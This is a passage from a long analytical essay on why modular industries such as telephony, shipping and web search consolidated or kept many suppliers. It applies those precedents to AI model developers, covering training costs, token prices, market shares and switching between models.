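He does think standards bodies can make concentration less likely. They can write standards for popular services that don't yet connect, make it easier to switch suppliers, and limit what companies in the middle of a connection can see. Encryption, for example, largely stopped internet providers from reading and altering web pages on the way to a reader. But a website that uses a CDN usually lets the CDN decrypt its traffic, so some of that power has moved to a company the site chose.

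Standards can also make a market harder to enter. Suppliers add their own incompatible features if a standard is too simple, but few companies can afford to implement one that covers everything. Nottingham gives web browsers as an example. Anyone may write a browser from the public standards, but these have become so long that Microsoft gave up its own browser engine and adopted the one behind Google's Chrome. Three engines, from Google, Apple and Mozilla, now run nearly all browsers.

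Lawmakers can require companies to use a standard they would otherwise ignore. Nottingham sees this as an opportunity for engineers but warns that badly designed rules could conflict with how the internet works.

### Why new protocols meet the same economics

Geoff Huston, chief scientist of APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, puts more weight on investors. In *An economic perspective on Internet centrality* (2023), he argues that replacing the web's protocols would make little difference. A digital service can add customers at very little cost, so it can grow far larger than most older businesses. As it grows, its data improve the service and its users attract others.

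Investors know this, so they look for companies that might become monopolies. According to Huston, they would rather fund the first company in a new market than a second company to compete with an established one. This would explain why large profits in search didn't attract many challengers.

Huston's account fits ride-hailing and social networks better than search. Microsoft did fund a second search engine, Bing, for twenty years, and it still had only about 6% of US searches. Huston also seems to overemphasize data, given the small improvement that Allcott and colleagues predicted for Bing. His explanation largely omits defaults, which Google had to buy.

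David Rosenthal's *It Isn't About The Technology* (2018) applies similar reasoning to people who want to rebuild the web. Rosenthal, a former Sun Microsystems engineer, supported their goal but thought they were trying to solve an economic problem with technology. Berners-Lee's Solid project, for example, would store each person's data in a "pod" that they controlled. Rosenthal expected universities to rent space for their researchers' pods from a large company, because they already outsourced almost everything else.

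Rosenthal's main example is Diaspora, an open-source social network launched in 2011. Six years later it had just under 60,000 active users, while Facebook had 1.37 billion daily users. Nobody had a plan for persuading people to leave a network that all their friends used. Rosenthal argued that if Diaspora had become a threat, Facebook could have bought the team or copied its best features. Copying would have been easy because the code was public and Facebook didn't have the extra costs of a decentralized system.

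More recent networks have done better than he expected. Bluesky, whose protocol lets users move their accounts to another company's servers, had more than 40 million registered users by late 2025. Many joined because they disliked changes at Twitter, which gave them a reason to leave together. But nearly all Bluesky users still used servers run by Bluesky itself. An open protocol can attract many users and still leave them relying on one supplier, because most see no benefit in choosing another.

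### Better products and the arrival of AI answers

In the late 1990s people could choose between AltaVista, Lycos, HotBot and other search engines, and many moved to Google because its results were better, not because it paid to be the default. Even Vaheesan, a strong critic of the company, accepts this in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026). Users have also benefited from free search, reliable email and protection from attacks, and Nottingham agrees that large suppliers can lower costs and improve security.

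AltaVista lost its position quickly, and it is reasonable to infer from the 1990s that today's leaders could too. But Google has contracts with phone makers, a browser and two decades of advertising revenue, which AltaVista did not have. The better test is whether a new product can take users from Google now.

AI chatbots are the strongest challenge so far to Google's position in search. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and many of them ask it questions they would once have typed into a search engine. Apple's Eddy Cue testified in May 2025 that searches in Safari had fallen in April for the first time. Google replied that its total searches were still growing.

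Mehta and Brinkema both cited AI as a reason to be cautious about breaking up Google. Montoya thinks events since Mehta's decision have gone the opposite way from what Mehta expected. Google put AI answers at the top of its search results, and its search revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was 17% higher than a year earlier. In January 2026 Apple chose Google's AI models for a new version of its assistant, Siri. StatCounter still put Google's share of the search market at about 90% in early 2026, but it counts visits that search engines send to websites, so it misses questions that people ask a chatbot instead.

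The websites in those search results have lost more than Google has. The Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result 8% of the time, compared with 15% when it didn't. They clicked on a source inside the summary about 1% of the time. Summaries tend to appear for different kinds of question, so they may not account for the whole gap. Publishers had little power to refuse, because in 2025 a site that kept its text out of Google's summaries also lost the short extracts under its ordinary links.

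## Conditions under which modular systems kept many suppliers

Electricity, telephones, operating systems, cloud computing and the web can't show how common consolidation is among modular systems, because they were chosen for having consolidated. If there were 200 modular systems, the same five examples could be chosen whether 20 or 180 of them had consolidated.

Consolidated industries alone can't show what causes consolidation. Large suppliers had lower costs in most of these industries, but they may also have had lower costs in industries that kept many suppliers. Consolidated industries are also easier to notice because they produce more lawsuits and public inquiries than industries with many suppliers, such as stereo equipment.

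Four systems with open interfaces are useful comparisons: audio equipment, the networks that form the internet, mobile telephony where customers can keep their numbers when they switch carriers, and container shipping. Mobile carriers and shipping lines consolidated anyway, so an open interface isn't always enough to prevent consolidation.

### Audio components

A hi-fi owner can buy a turntable, an amplifier and loudspeakers from three companies and connect them with a few cables. Langlois and Robertson, in *Networks and innovation in a modular system* (1992), trace this arrangement to the years after the Second World War, when small specialist firms began selling components. Most could not afford to make a whole system. Separate hi-fi shops let customers listen to different combinations, so a component that didn't work with the others was hard to sell.

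One large company, RCA, did try to own an interface. In 1948 its competitor Columbia introduced the long-playing record, which turned at 33 revolutions a minute. Columbia didn't make record players, so it helped the manufacturer Philco produce one. It also offered to license the format to competing record companies. RCA responded with a 45-rpm record whose large centre hole didn't fit other companies' players, but a small metal or plastic disc in the hole made it fit. In about a year and a half, RCA's record business lost $4.5 million while Columbia made $3 million. In January 1950 RCA gave in and started selling long-playing records too.

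Langlois and Robertson argue that modular systems keep many suppliers only when economies of scale in assembly are low. A listener can connect an amplifier about as cheaply as a factory can. Cars, however, were so much cheaper to build in very large numbers that standard parts didn't save most small carmakers. American carmakers agreed on standards for parts from 1910, which cut the types of steel tubing from 1,600 to 210 and the types of lock washer from 800 to 16. Small carmakers wanted these standards so that they could share suppliers, but Ford and General Motors largely ignored them because each could use a supplier's entire output.

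The evidence on audio is mostly qualitative, and Langlois and Robertson give no market shares. In 1992 they thought most buyers were satisfied with complete systems from companies such as Pioneer and Sony. Brands have also come under common ownership. In 2025 Samsung's subsidiary Harman, which already owned seven brands including JBL and Mark Levinson, agreed to pay $350 million for seven more, including Denon and Bowers & Wilkins (Stereophile's *Sound United Finds a New Home with Harman*), and it has since completed the purchase. But owners of Bowers & Wilkins loudspeakers can still connect them to an amplifier from a company unrelated to Samsung.

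### Networks that connect by choice

The internet consisted of 5,039 provider networks in 2011, according to *Survey of Characteristics of Internet Carrier Interconnection Agreements* (Woodcock and Adhikari, 2011). A network can pay another to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet, which is called *transit*. Two networks can also exchange their own customers' traffic directly, usually without payment, which is called *peering*. Woodcock and Adhikari collected details of about 142,000 peering agreements and found that more than 99% had no written contract.

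Networks peer because it saves both money. Suppose two networks exchange enough traffic that each pays $5,000 a month to send it through a transit company. If a direct link costs each $1,000 a month, each saves $4,000.

The larger internet network also gains less by refusing to connect than Bell did. When Bell refused, an independent company's subscribers could not call Bell's. An internet network that can't get a peering agreement can pay a transit company to deliver the same traffic. In October 2005 the carrier Level 3 cut its direct link to a competitor, Cogent, and some of their customers lost contact with each other for several days, but customers with a second provider stayed connected.

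In *Interconnection agreements at scale*, Hannigan and Snijders (2017) call it a myth that all interconnection rests on a handshake, because informal arrangements don't protect critical business interests. The survey also counted every agreement equally. In 2014 Woodcock calculated that a link between Netflix and Verizon would make up 0.0007% of the cases, although Netflix reportedly accounted for about a third of internet traffic. That year Netflix agreed to pay Comcast and Verizon for direct connections. Transit companies could reach Comcast's and Verizon's household customers only through those two companies' own networks, which made them bottlenecks for this traffic.

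Even so, Nottingham points out that companies established most of the internet's interoperability voluntarily. Thousands of networks have stayed connected without orders like those telephone regulators issued.

### Mobile carriers and portable numbers

Since November 2003, American mobile customers have been able to keep their numbers when they change carriers. *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition* (Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu, 2025) found that prices then fell by 5.4%, or about $130 over a two-year contract. *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare* (Cho, Ferreira and Telang, 2016) found that prices fell by at least 4.15% across 15 European Union countries.

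The effect on concentration is less consistent. *Political Determinants of Competition in the Mobile Telecommunication Industry* (Faccio and Zingales, 2018), which covers 148 countries, finds that the two largest carriers' combined market share is 4 percentage points lower on average under number portability. This difference is modest. If three carriers had 40%, 40% and 20% of a market and the two leaders each lost two points to the third, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would fall only from 3,600 to 3,464.

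Number portability can even help the largest carrier. *Price Competition with Reduced Consumer Switching Costs* (Shi et al., 2006) studies Hong Kong, where calls within a network cost less than calls to another network. Suppose a minute costs 2 cents within a network and 10 cents between networks, and one carrier has 60% of customers while the other has 40%. Someone who calls people at random for 100 minutes pays $5.20 on the larger network and $6.80 on the smaller. With portability, customers who had stayed on the smaller network to keep their numbers can switch and save $1.60.

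Carriers can also replace one obstacle to switching with another. Gandelman, Roldán and Viera report in *An Examination of Numerical Portability in Mobile Communication in Uruguay* that carriers there signed up more customers to postpaid contracts after number portability began. Market concentration rose when measured by subscribers and fell when measured by data traffic.

In the United States, customers moved towards better networks. Verizon and AT&T cut prices by almost the same percentage, but Verizon, with the highest quality ratings, gained 1.3 percentage points of market share, while AT&T, with the lowest, lost 4.2. Mergers then reduced the number of national carriers from six in 2003 to three now. The Federal Communications Commission reported in 2010 that concentration had risen 32% since 2003, according to Network Computing's *FCC Releases Mobile Market Analysis*.

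These mergers explain the increase better than portability does, and Chen and colleagues ended their study in June 2004 to avoid the mergers' effects. The Department of Justice concluded in 2025 that the regional carrier UScellular could not keep up with the rising cost of investing in its network. It also found that the three national carriers had more than 90% of subscriptions and more than 80% of the mobile spectrum. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said he doesn't share the department's concerns about consolidation and pointed to the mobile services that cable companies sell.

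### Standard boxes on fewer shipping lines

In the early years of container shipping, each company used its own boxes. Pan-Atlantic's were 33 feet long and Matson's were 24. According to the historian Marc Levinson in *Setting the standard* (Australian National Maritime Museum, 2018), the New York Central Railroad saw an advantage in incompatible containers because customers who used them couldn't send their freight by the Pennsylvania Railroad. By 1966 engineers had negotiated an international standard of 20 or 40 feet, and Pan-Atlantic's former owner, Malcom McLean, had let everyone use his company's patent on corner fittings for free.

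The container standard has stayed open, but the shipping lines have consolidated. UNCTAD's *Consolidation and Competition in Container Shipping* (2022) reports that the 20 largest lines had 48% of the world's container capacity in 1996 and 91% in 2022. The main reason is ship size. A container ship needs a crew of 20 to 30 whether it carries 6,000 containers or 24,000, and larger ships use less fuel per container. Between 2006 and 2022 the capacity of the largest ship rose by 156%, while container trade grew by 75%.

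Suppose a route carries 96,000 containers a week and every line needs a weekly sailing to attract customers. If all ships sail full, the route has room for 16 lines with ships of 6,000 containers, but only four with ships of 24,000. The standard container contributed to the use of larger ships, because once any port could handle it, lines could invest in ships that carried only containers. The rotary converter had a similar effect on electricity, since it let one large power station serve districts with different equipment.

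Based on the fleet figures in Container News' *Shipping alliances carriers and MSC control almost 83% of market*, the concentration index for 2026 is about 1,100, well below the 1,800 threshold. But most of the large lines belong to alliances that share space on their ships. Counting each alliance as one company would raise the index to about 1,900, though this overstates their unity because members set their own prices. Worldwide figures also hide higher concentration in small markets. In early 2022, 56 countries had four or fewer lines serving them, so the index in each was at least 2,500.

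Shipowners are less concentrated than shipping lines. In 2022 the five largest lines controlled two-thirds of capacity, while the five largest owners had a third, because lines charter about half their ships. A company with a single ship can charter it to a line, but running a worldwide weekly service takes many ships.

### Six candidate conditions

These cases and the earlier ones suggest six conditions that might keep many suppliers in a layer:

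1. A supplier can reach its lowest cost per unit with a small share of the market, say a tenth.
2. No competing or neighbouring supplier owns the essential interface or can change it alone.
3. Where customers need to reach one another, networks must connect or find it profitable to do so.
4. Customers can change suppliers and take their data and numbers with them.
5. *Multi-homing*, or using several competing suppliers at once, adds little cost.
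6. The owner of a bottleneck doesn't compete with the firms that depend on it.

The table applies them to 12 layers. A dash means that the condition doesn't apply.

| Layer | 1. Scale | 2. Interface | 3. Connection | 4. Exit | 5. Multi-homing | 6. Separation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago electricity, 1900s | No | Yes | — | Partly | No | No | Near-monopoly |
| US telephone service, 1907 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Bell dominant by the 1920s |
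| US telephone equipment, 1980 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Many makers |
| PC assembly, 1990s | Yes | No | — | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many makers |
| PC operating systems, 1990s | No | No | No | No | No | No | Microsoft above 90% |
| Cloud infrastructure, Europe | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Two firms with 30% to 40% each |
| Web search, US | No | Yes | — | Yes | Yes | No | Google at 89% in 2020 |
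| Email | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | A few dominate, many remain |
| Audio components | Yes | Yes | — | Yes | Yes | — | Many makers |
| Internet networks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | 5,039 networks in 2011 |
| US mobile service since 2003 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Three firms above 90% |
| Container lines | No | Yes | — | Yes | Yes | No | Top 20 rose from 48% to 91% |

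Some of these entries are debatable, and independent evidence about costs helps to avoid assuming that scale advantages were large wherever few firms survived. Larger ships saved a lot on crew, and larger power stations saved a lot on fuel. For PCs, by contrast, Langlois and Robertson cite a 1986 estimate that final assembly added only $10 to the cost of a machine.

### Which conditions survive the comparison

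A condition is necessary if no layer keeps many suppliers without it, and sufficient if every layer that meets it keeps many.

Early limits to scale seem necessary for a layer to keep many suppliers, since no layer in the table with large advantages from scale kept many. They aren't sufficient, because Bell came to dominate telephone service even though an exchange's costs per subscriber rose as it grew.

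A modular system can keep many suppliers even when companies own its interfaces. Hundreds of manufacturers built PCs around interfaces owned by Intel and Microsoft, which wanted as many manufacturers as possible, but the manufacturers had little control over the terms. An unowned interface also doesn't guarantee many suppliers, since shipping lines consolidated around a free standard.

Connection between rival suppliers' networks isn't always necessary for a market to keep many suppliers, since it is irrelevant to products such as loudspeakers. It may be necessary for products with strong network effects, at least in the long run. Independent telephone companies had half of America's telephones in 1907, when most of them still weren't connected to Bell, but they couldn't keep that share. Connection isn't sufficient either, since US mobile carriers connect to one another and their market still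 consolidated.

A market can keep several suppliers even when switching is hard and using more than one supplier at once isn't affordable. In early 2003, American mobile customers lost their numbers if they switched carriers, and few paid for two, yet there were more national carriers than there are today. Nor are easy switching and affordable use of several suppliers enough together to prevent concentration. Web search is concentrated even though anyone can try another search engine in seconds and keep using Google as well.

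Separation isn't necessary either. AT&T was still making telephones in 1980, when other companies were selling theirs for use on its network. Separation also doesn't guarantee many suppliers. Microsoft and Intel didn't compete with hard disk makers, but economies of scale still reduced those makers to three.

Modular systems kept many suppliers when three conditions held together: scale advantages ran out early, everyone could use the interface on similar terms, and networks connected where customers needed them to. Audio components, telephone equipment, PC assembly and the internet's networks met all three, and no layer in the table consolidated after meeting them.

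Four successes are too few to isolate the effect of each condition. Six conditions, each met or unmet, can combine in 64 ways, but the table has only 12 rows, several of them nearly identical. For example, most of the concentrated layers lack separation, but most also lack early limits to scale, so the table can't show how much each absence contributed.

The rows also overlap. Verizon and today's AT&T grew out of the old Bell companies, early internet users connected over telephone lines, and Google and Microsoft each appear in several layers. Most of the cases are American and fell under the same courts. A single counterexample in the table is enough to refute a claim that one condition is always sufficient. The table is much weaker evidence for the combination of conditions that survived, and it can't be used to estimate the probability that a new technology will consolidate.

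### Preventing a bottleneck or limiting its owner

The conditions differ in kind. Separation, for example, limits how an owner can use a bottleneck but does not remove it. In the system with five modules, a sole supplier of the fifth module could charge 60. If it also sold one of the other modules, a law might make it give up that business. It would then have no reason to favour that product over its competitors', but it could still charge 60 for the fifth module.

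Lower switching costs help customers only if they have another supplier to switch to. In the same example, removing a switching cost of 15 cut the supplier's highest price from 45 to 30 because customers had an alternative, though a worse one. With no alternative, the price would have stayed at 60. This fits the evidence on number portability, which lowered prices fairly reliably but increased the number of carriers much less reliably.

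Cheap multi-homing also helps buyers only while their suppliers remain separate companies. A manufacturer that uses three shipping lines can give more cargo to whichever is cheapest, but it loses that option if the three merge.

Economies of scale that run out early, an open interface and connection between networks do more to prevent a bottleneck, because they let a second supplier survive. But these conditions aren't always enough. Email servers connect freely, for example, yet a small provider still depends on Gmail to accept its messages.

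### Technology, strategy and law

Technology explains much of the difference in the number of suppliers. Large turbines and large ships favour large companies under almost any management. Market growth can partly offset this. In Viet Nam, the number of shipping lines rose from 40 to 55 between 2006 and 2022, while the worldwide average per country fell from 18 to 13.

Technology alone poorly explains why telephone service consolidated, since Bell had higher costs than many of its competitors. Bell's decision to connect with some independents and not others mattered more. Refusing to connect works when a firm has something that others can't replace, and only Bell could connect a call to its subscribers. RCA also used an incompatible interface against its competitors, but this failed because a cheap plastic disc let RCA's records play on other companies' players.

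Strategy often explains which firm leads an industry better than it explains how many firms remain. Sea-Intelligence's *MSC's gain, Maersk and COSCO's loss* reports that the shipping line MSC gained nearly 10 percentage points of market share between 2010 and 2025 without buying competitors. Maersk lost 0.9 points, even though it bought a line with about 3% of the market. Different decisions could have put Maersk first without making small ships economical.

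Comparing countries is the best way to isolate the effect of law, because mobile carriers everywhere use similar equipment. Faccio and Zingales found lower prices and less concentration where rules favoured competition, with no sign of worse service or lower investment. Countries with such rules may differ in other ways, but prices also fell within countries when the rules changed to favour competition.

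Law also includes the decisions of competition authorities. The United States, Denmark and Germany scored almost the same on their telecom rules, yet average revenue per subscriber was $67.60 in the United States, $31.01 in Denmark and $23.28 in Germany. Faccio and Zingales suggest that weaker antitrust enforcement explains some of the gap. They also found better service in the United States, and higher American incomes probably contribute to the gap too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

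Industries partly shape the legal rules that govern them. In the same data, carriers with more political connections operated under rules less favourable to competition. Insull campaigned for the state commissions that later regulated him. In shipping, removing the rules that reserved cargo for national fleets first intensified competition, then made it easier for lines to merge across borders.

On this evidence, technology usually determines how many suppliers a layer can support, while strategy and law have more influence over which companies those are and what they can charge. The telephone is the main exception, because Bell's refusal to connect with competitors drove out companies whose costs were low enough for them to survive.

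### Wu's cycle and Noll's trend

Tim Wu gives strategy and law a much larger role. In *The Master Switch* (2010), he describes a cycle in which a communications technology begins open, a company or small group closes it, and a new technology eventually breaks their control. His examples, as summarized in Alleyne's *The Master Switch in 2026* (2026), include the telephone, radio, television and cable. Almost anyone could broadcast on early radio, but control passed to a few companies after governments began requiring licences and issued only a small number.

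Wu uses the term "Kronos effect", after the Greek god who ate his children, for a dominant company's efforts to destroy possible successors. In the 1930s AT&T ordered its own laboratory to stop research on magnetic recording because managers feared that people would use the telephone less if their calls could be recorded. Wu proposes keeping the major functions of information industries in separate companies. Alleyne agrees that competition law is important but thinks markets now change too quickly for the boundaries between those functions to stay clear.

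The telecommunications writer A. Michael Noll argues nearly the opposite in *Telecom technology decentralization usually wins*. He gives four examples:

- many small mobile antennas replaced one large one;
- millions of websites took the place of a planned central database called Videotex;
- internet routers replaced switches in central telephone offices;
- personal computers replaced shared mainframes.

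Noll is right about where the equipment went, but his examples concern location, not ownership. Three companies are the main owners of American mobile networks, which have hundreds of thousands of antennas. Noll notes that search services such as Google and Bing make all the separate websites look like one giant source of information, and Google came to dominate search. Personal computers put machines on individual desks, but nearly all of them ran Microsoft's software. Equipment can spread out while control becomes more concentrated, so Noll's trend can happen at the same time as the shift from open to closed systems in Wu's cycle.

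Wu's cycle describes the telephone and the web fairly well, but it is weak as a prediction because it sets no length for open or closed periods, so almost any industry will eventually fit. Wu also chose industries in which control had become concentrated, so his examples have the same selection problem as the five technologies here. The internet has still had many networks for three decades, even as companies that use those networks became dominant.

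### What forced reopening achieved

Governments have reopened several concentrated layers, often after a very long time. The dates of concentration in the table are approximate.

| Layer | Concentrated by | Forced open | Years | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US telephone equipment | 1921 | 1968 | 47 | Many makers entered |
| US long-distance calls | 1921 | 1984 | 63 | AT&T's share fell from about 90% to under half by the late 1990s |
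| US local telephone service | 1921 | 1996 | 75 | Competitors lost most leased access to switches after 2004 |
| US electricity generation | 1915 | 1978 | 63 | Independents produced about two-fifths of the total by the mid-2020s |
| PC operating systems | 1990 | 2002 | 12 | Windows still had around 90% of desktops at the end of the decade |

Competition lasted where new suppliers could operate at a reasonable cost. Microwave radio had made long-distance telephone routes cheaper before the Bell break-up, and building larger power stations no longer saved much fuel by the time Congress opened electricity generation to competition. Telephone equipment makers needed only a standard socket. But rivals in local telephone service still needed Bell's wires, and rivals to Windows still needed applications, which the 2002 settlement did not provide.

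Old monopolies can also influence a market long after it reopens to competition. Chen and colleagues found that a mobile carrier's overlap with the territory of the Bell company it came from still helped to predict its market share in 2003, 19 years after the Bell System was broken up.

Reopening a market to competition can help customers before concentration changes much. In 2013, Mexico introduced rules to promote telecom competition. Faccio and Zingales report that average revenue per mobile user fell by 47% and mobile traffic rose by 59% between 2012 and 2016. Telcel, the dominant carrier when the reform began, still had more than half of the country's mobile lines in 2023.

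## How far the precedents apply to AI services

The modular systems that kept many suppliers shared three conditions, and AI services come fairly close to meeting two of them. Their interfaces are mostly open, and their customers rarely need one supplier's network to connect with another's. AI services do much worse on the third condition, early limits to scale, because a leading model costs so much to develop. A few developers now take most of the money that businesses spend on AI.

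### One general model or many services

The argument that separate services would spread power depends on the premise that firms can build advanced AI competitively in separate pieces. When Drexler set out his services model in 2019, developers usually trained a new system for each task. They have since learned to train one large model on text of every kind and adapt it to particular tasks at little extra cost. The main objection to the premise is that the same model can now serve as translator, programmer and customer-service agent.

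Suppose a specialist model costs $50 million to train from scratch, while a general model costs $1 billion plus $1 million for each task its developer adapts it to. For ten tasks, specialists cost $500 million and the general model $1.01 billion. For 100 tasks, specialists cost $5 billion and the general model $1.1 billion. The general model is cheaper from 21 tasks onward.

Economists call such savings *economies of scope*. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, expect them to be very large in AI, since the same model can correct an essay, plan a holiday and find errors in computer code. Payment records from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and a bill-payment service, fit this view. In October 2026, 69.5% of AI spending by Ramp's American business customers went to four lines of general models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, according to *New Fronts in the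 AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp employee Ara Kharazian (2026).

Defenders of separate services reply that a general model rarely works alone. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which "judge" models score many other models on qualities such as factual accuracy, and a "router" uses the scores to send each question to the most suitable one. A legal question might go to a model trained on recent case law, and a simple sum to a very cheap model. Most of the paper's authors work at Martian, a company that develops routers, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

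But larger companies have started to sell similar systems. Patience (2026) reports in *Patience on AI* that Google's new *agent* (an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, often using other software) chooses between its own Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude for each job, and that Microsoft has released a small model for routing requests. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers a year of traffic on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from dozens of companies. It reports that agents used a tool in 80% of their requests there in October.

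These systems are modular, but most consist of many tools around a few general models, and a router can only choose among existing models. Quirke and colleagues also acknowledge that most people use a single product for everything, which makes it hard for good specialist models to find customers. So the premise holds in a narrower form, in which a firm can build a competitive AI service, but usually only on another firm's general model.

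### Training as a fixed cost

Korinek and Vipra divide the cost of a general model into initial training, adaptation to each use, and the computing needed to answer requests. Only the last cost rises with each request. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Suppose training costs $1 billion and processing a million tokens costs $1. A developer that sells 100 trillion tokens has to charge $11 per million to cover its costs, while one that sells 1,000 trillion can charge $2. Insull had the same reason to spread the interest on his machinery over as many customers as he could.

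The number of developers that can survive depends on whether the market grows faster than the cost of staying in it. Suppose customers pay $10 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend $1 billion a year to keep up with the best competitors. Ten developers can break even. If that spending triples while the $10 billion only doubles, only six can. Korinek and Vipra cited an estimate that spending on computing for leading models had roughly tripled every year. They saw a growing force towards natural monopoly, but said a fast-growing market could offset it.

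Businesses spent $177 billion on using AI in 2026, 5.4 times as much as a year earlier, according to *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2026). New developers have also joined the leading ones. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and 17 months later it had the third-ranked model. Patience counts Muse Wonder, released in October 2026, as Meta's first model to match those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But Musk is one of the world's richest people and Meta is one of the world's largest companies, so neither developer resembles the newcomer in the second premise, which needs little money to enter because it makes only one small part.

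Such newcomers do exist in other layers. OpenRouter added about 1.8 models a day in 2026, and the number of companies running models for its customers rose from 78 to 131. Companies can easily enter the market by hosting other developers' models or by building tools and applications. Developing the most capable models has been open mainly to companies with enormous resources.

### How much computing a leading model takes

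The fixed cost may be smaller than outsiders thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than extra computing to recent gains in model capabilities. He also wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

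A rough calculation shows why this matters for entry. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, which hundreds of companies could afford.

They would still need to know how to use the chips. The figure covers the training of finished models, not the experiments that showed Anthropic how to train them, and Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. "Most" also allows exceptions, and a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion thread, points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

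Anthropic guards its methods closely. When the nonprofit evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Some methods also do little for small developers that learn them. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵.

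Kaplan's account therefore suggests that the main barrier is the research, which is also a fixed cost. Research is a less secure barrier than a power station because researchers change jobs and competitors can rediscover a method. The source is a company describing itself, but the disclosure isn't obviously self-serving. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the figures hurt Anthropic competitively, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also supported lowering a regulatory threshold to 10²⁵ operations, which would cover more of Anthropic's own models, though also more of its smaller competitors'.

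### Tokens, dollars and market shares

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, the developer has published so that others can run it. Open-weight models handled 31% of the tokens on OpenRouter in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Yet closed models, whose weights the developers keep to themselves, still took nearly three-quarters of the money. If their share of spending was 75%, the average price of a closed-model token, divided by that of an open-weight token, was

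(75 ÷ 22) ÷ (25 ÷ 78) ≈ 10.6

A closed-model token therefore cost roughly eleven times as much as an open-weight one. The estimate is rough because OpenRouter doesn't say which week the spending share refers to. Using the token share from two weeks earlier, 73%, gives a ratio of about eight. Prices also vary by type of token. A token that a model writes costs 28 times as much as one it rereads from temporary storage. If agents that keep rereading the same files mostly use open-weight models, the gap for the same piece of work is smaller than eleven to one.

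The token share measures how much text the models process, regardless of its value, so an agent that reads an 80,000-token file ten times adds 800,000 tokens to the total. The spending share measures what customers pay, so it better indicates which developers can finance the next model. Neither share measures how much customers would lose without closed models, which is what matters for control.

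Menlo Ventures found a similar pattern among larger businesses, though they used open-weight models much less.

| Customers | Open-weight share of use | Open-weight share of spending | Closed price ÷ open-weight price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, late November 2026 | 78% | just over 25% | about 11 |
| Enterprises, Menlo Ventures, 2026 | 19% | 4% | about 6 |

Menlo estimates that frontier developers received 69% of what enterprises spent on using AI in 2026, up from 50% a year earlier. Other companies' revenue from this spending still rose from about $16.5 billion to $55 billion. Anthropic received 55% of what businesses paid to connect their own software to a model, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Those shares alone contribute 4,067 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, more than twice the threshold for high concentration.

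Menlo invests in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, so it has a financial interest in showing Anthropic far ahead. Ramp's payment records show a much closer contest. In October, 44.8% of the businesses in its data paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. But Ramp's percentages count a business that spends $20 the same as one that spends $20 million, and its records leave out large companies that use other payment systems.

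Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a third ranking, based on a survey. Of 162 enterprises that named a main platform for running agents in August, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. The respondents volunteered, and the sample changes from month to month. These sources measure different things and disagree about who leads, but in all of them a handful of developers are far ahead of the rest.

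A choice of several models can also hide dependence on a single supplier, because competing models may all rely on the same cloud provider or chip maker, as Marciniak (2026) notes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*. Korinek and Vipra cite a bank's estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for graphics chips used in data centres. That figure is old and leaves out the chips that Google designs for itself. Microsoft also has its own AI chip and plans to introduce the third generation in 2027. Still, the premise that every important layer has many suppliers looks weakest for chips.

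### Changing models and using several

A program that uses a language model mostly sends it text and gets text back, so a company offering a rival model has far less to match than IBM did when it tried to copy the thousands of programming interfaces in Windows. OpenRouter's customers reach all its models through one interface, so a developer can often try another model by changing a name in the program. The connections between models and tools are also fairly open. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a set of rules for these connections, in 2024. OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year, and Anthropic then handed it to an independent foundation.

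Customers shift their spending between AI providers. Marshall reports that in the week of 7 September 2026, OpenRouter's customers spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024. Customers who switch still have to check that the new model does the job as well as the old one, and sometimes they have to rewrite their prompts.

Ramp's figures also show that many businesses use more than one supplier. In October, 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for some kind of AI. The shares that paid Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of Ramp's businesses (85.4 − 56.8) must have paid both, or at least half of those that paid for any AI. Korinek and Vipra had worried that flat monthly subscriptions would discourage people from using more than one provider, and had suggested services that offer several models for a single fee.

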